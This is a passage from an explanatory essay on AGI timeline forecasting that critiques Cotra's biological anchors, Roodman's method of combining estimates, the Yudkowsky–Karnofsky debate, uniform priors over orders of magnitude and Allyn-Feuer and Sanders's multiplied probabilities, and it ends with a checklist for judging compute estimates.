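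The early dates were also wrong because effective computation, which combines hardware with better methods, grew faster than expected. Cotra had forecast growth of 3.6-fold a year. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that it was 10.7-fold. Growing by ten orders of magnitude takes 18 years at the first rate and less than 10 at the second. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year instead of 30%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition for that estimate, and had written that she spent less time on it than on any other part. When John Crox put the measured values into a 2023 revision of her model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

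Marius Hobbhahn had warned that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as growth rates. Cotra gave the computing requirement a range of about 22 orders of magnitude, but growth rates need ranges too, because errors in them compound every year.

More recent forecasts rely less on biology. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses METR's time horizons to set its requirement for an AI that can replace a company's programmers. That threshold is lower than AGI, but it is based on what AI systems have done.

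### When to average estimates and when to multiply them

David Roodman, who reviewed Cotra's draft in 2020, objected to averaging the anchors. He argued, as quoted in the online discussion *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, that they all measure the same quantity. The standard way to combine independent measurements of the same quantity is to multiply their probability distributions and rescale the result. For two bell curves, this gives an average weighted by the inverse square of each spread.

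Combining the unadjusted lifetime figure with the evolution anchor in this way gives

(24/2² + 41/3²) ÷ (1/2² + 1/3²) ≈ 29.2

with a spread of 1.7. The combined estimate of 10^29.2 FLOP is one that both anchors consider very unlikely, since it lies well above one and far below the other. Roodman knew that this could happen and considered it the least unlikely value given both. His main aim was to get forecasters to reconcile their frameworks, and he favoured a single model of both the search for a learning method and the learning itself.

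Commenters replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses about which kind of AI will come first. The lifetime anchor is about right if a child's way of learning can be written down directly, but far too low if people have to repeat evolution. Combining the two hypotheses does not imply an answer in between, so averaging is correct here.

The difference affects the estimated benefit of more hardware. With equal weights on the two anchors, averaging gives about a 50% chance that 10^29.4 FLOP is enough, and multiplying gives 54%. With a hundred times more computing power, averaging still gives about 50%, while multiplying gives 89%.

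One commenter added that if reaching any of several thresholds is enough, the forecaster should use the lowest. Several methods may work for AGI, and people will probably use whichever one they know that needs the least computing. Averaging the methods' requirements would therefore overstate how much computing is needed.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach, however the estimates are weighted. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written as imaginary dialogues, he points out that a brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once a computer can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people miss this only because they don't know the details of how either one computes.

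He says the date of AGI depends on three things: how much hardware exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware AGI would need at each level of that knowledge. People can plot the first on a graph. They know almost nothing about the other two, and ignorance of either one is enough to ruin the forecast.

Yudkowsky also argues that an estimate based on today's most efficient method will tend to be too high, because knowledge mostly accumulates and the computation needed to build a mind should keep falling. Cotra did allow for better methods by assuming that the requirement halves at a steady rate, but he doubts that a steady rate can represent them. If her rate had held in the past, the methods of 2006 could have produced a professional-level Go player with only 8 to 16 times the computation that AlphaGo used. He finds this absurd, and later evidence that the transformer's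 advantage grows with scale supports him.

His remaining complaint is that forecasters always seem to put AI about thirty years away, a pattern known as Platt's law. Cotra's 2020 forecast, with a median of 2050, fits that pattern. This is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't identify a mistake in her calculation.

Karnofsky replies that the anchors are useful as bounds. By the time someone can afford an expensive method, somebody will probably have used it or a cheaper one, so the possibility of new methods doesn't undermine the forecast. He also thinks the comparison with watts fails. He would take a forecast based on power seriously too if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, and had begun to match insects at roughly the power an insect's brain uses. He thinks there is evidence of this kind for computation.

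Yudkowsky answers that a bound holds only if the method works at all. He suspected that the GPT design, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Models have since improved well past that point, but developers have also added reinforcement learning and other techniques, so this progress doesn't test his claim about the GPT design alone.

Karnofsky has the stronger argument about whether computation is worth measuring, because for six years more computation has come with more ability. Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error in Cotra's dates. Neither point shows that any particular anchor is close to the true requirement. An anchor used as a bound therefore needs a separate probability that the method works, and the true figure may be far from the bound.

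### Spreading probability evenly below a bound

In an online discussion of Karnofsky's reply, people disagreed about how much they could infer from a very high upper bound. One participant proposed spreading the probability evenly over the powers of ten between an amount of computing that is not enough for AGI and an amount that would be. If 10^23 FLOP is not enough and 10^43 would be, then without other information each of the 20 orders of magnitude gets 5%, which gives a 50% chance that 10^33 would be enough. If the range were 40 orders of magnitude wide, each would get 2.5%.

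A critic replied that tenfold reductions in computation are common within one kind of algorithm, but that a reduction by a factor of 10^10 usually requires a fundamentally different kind of algorithm. Knowing how much computation it would take to repeat evolution would then be almost no help in estimating how much the new method needs. The critic asked whether anything would change if the bound were 10^60. The defender answered that very large reductions are routine in computer science, and that the running time of one algorithm is often a useful guide to that of another.

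The rule gives reasonable-looking numbers for AGI. The largest training run so far used perhaps 10^27 FLOP without producing AGI, so that figure can serve as the lower end. With 10^41 as the upper end, the range spans 14 orders of magnitude. A supply of 10^29.4 FLOP covers 2.4 of them, so the rule gives a 17% chance that it is enough. Raising the upper end to 10^47 lowers the chance to 12%, so the rule is not very sensitive to errors in that bound.

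A much looser bound shows the problem with spreading probability evenly across orders of magnitude. One way to write a page of working code is to try every possible page of 2,000 characters. At eight bits per character, that takes up to 2^16,000 attempts, or about 10^4,800. Spreading the probability evenly across the orders of magnitude up to that bound gives only a 0.4% chance that less than 10^20 FLOP would be enough. Yet a programmer can write the page in a working day, during which a brain does about 3 × 10^19 FLOP by Carlsmith's estimate. The programmer doesn't try every page, so the number of attempts that would take doesn't indicate how much computation the task needs.

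The defender accepted that the rule has limits. For an astronomically wide range, he would have spread the probability over the logarithms of the exponents instead, which puts the middle estimate far lower. The choice of scale therefore assumes something about how much computation better methods can save. An even spread is a fair starting point when the range is moderate and nothing else is known. But estimators of AGI can learn from training runs, scaling laws and several candidate methods, and they should adjust the probabilities to fit that evidence.

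### Multiplying many conditions

Another way to judge the prospects is to list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Their target was AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and was in use on a large scale. They gave each condition a probability that assumed the earlier ones had been met:

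| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Industry produces cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
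| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The two researchers warned that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They said such an estimate could overlook other paths to the same result or fail to update each probability to reflect the earlier successes, but they believed they had avoided both errors.

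The second error is very easy to make. Suppose that each of ten steps has a 60% chance. If they are independent, all ten succeed 0.6% of the time. Now suppose the world is equally likely to be one where AI is easy, so that each step has a 90% chance, or one where it is hard and each has 30%. The average for each step is still 60%, but the chance that all ten succeed is

½ × 0.9^10 + ½ × 0.3^10 ≈ 17%

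Success at the first few steps is strong evidence that we are in the easy world, so the probabilities of the later steps should rise. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did adjust some of their probabilities, and thought AGI would make war and regulation more likely. Anyone using this method should check whether success at one step makes each later step more or less likely.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as AGI. An AI that does nearly all intellectual work doesn't need robots, and it could exist before it was cheap or widespread. Dropping the requirements for robots, the $25 limit and expanded production raises the product of the paper's own probabilities from 0.4% to 9%. The paper's title is therefore a poor guide to the chance of AGI in the sense used here.

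The lowest probability, 16%, depends heavily on one disputed estimate of the brain's computing speed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. Matching the brain at Carlsmith's figure takes two and a half H100s at 40% utilisation and costs about $6 an hour at 2026 rental prices, compared with about 800,000 chips and $2 million an hour at the middle of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range. They allowed for large errors in both directions, but anyone who accepts Carlsmith's figure should raise the 16% considerably.

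Treating alternatives as independent causes the opposite error, which is a weakness of Kokotajlo's estimate for his five projects.

### A checklist for judging an estimate

1. Is each number a rate or a total? To compare a supply in FLOP/s with a requirement in FLOP, one needs to know how long the job will run.

2. Does the supply use the peak rate or the rate achieved? If it uses the rate achieved, check that the utilisation figure comes from similar work.

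3. Is the requirement for running an AI or for producing one? The growth rate used for the supply should be for the same task.

4. Is the figure a bound or a best guess? For a bound, ask which method it applies to and how likely that method is to work.

5. Are the factors independent? Work out the answer again with the related assumptions all favourable, and then with all of them unfavourable.

6. Has any progress been counted twice? The 2.5-fold growth in hardware already includes cheaper chips, so multiplying it by another 1.3 would be wrong. Better methods can either lower the requirement or raise the effective supply. Since 2020 they have saved about three orders of magnitude, and counting them on both sides would make it six. Counting them once, in the example with Cotra's weights, raises the chance that the world's chips are enough from 7% to 24%.
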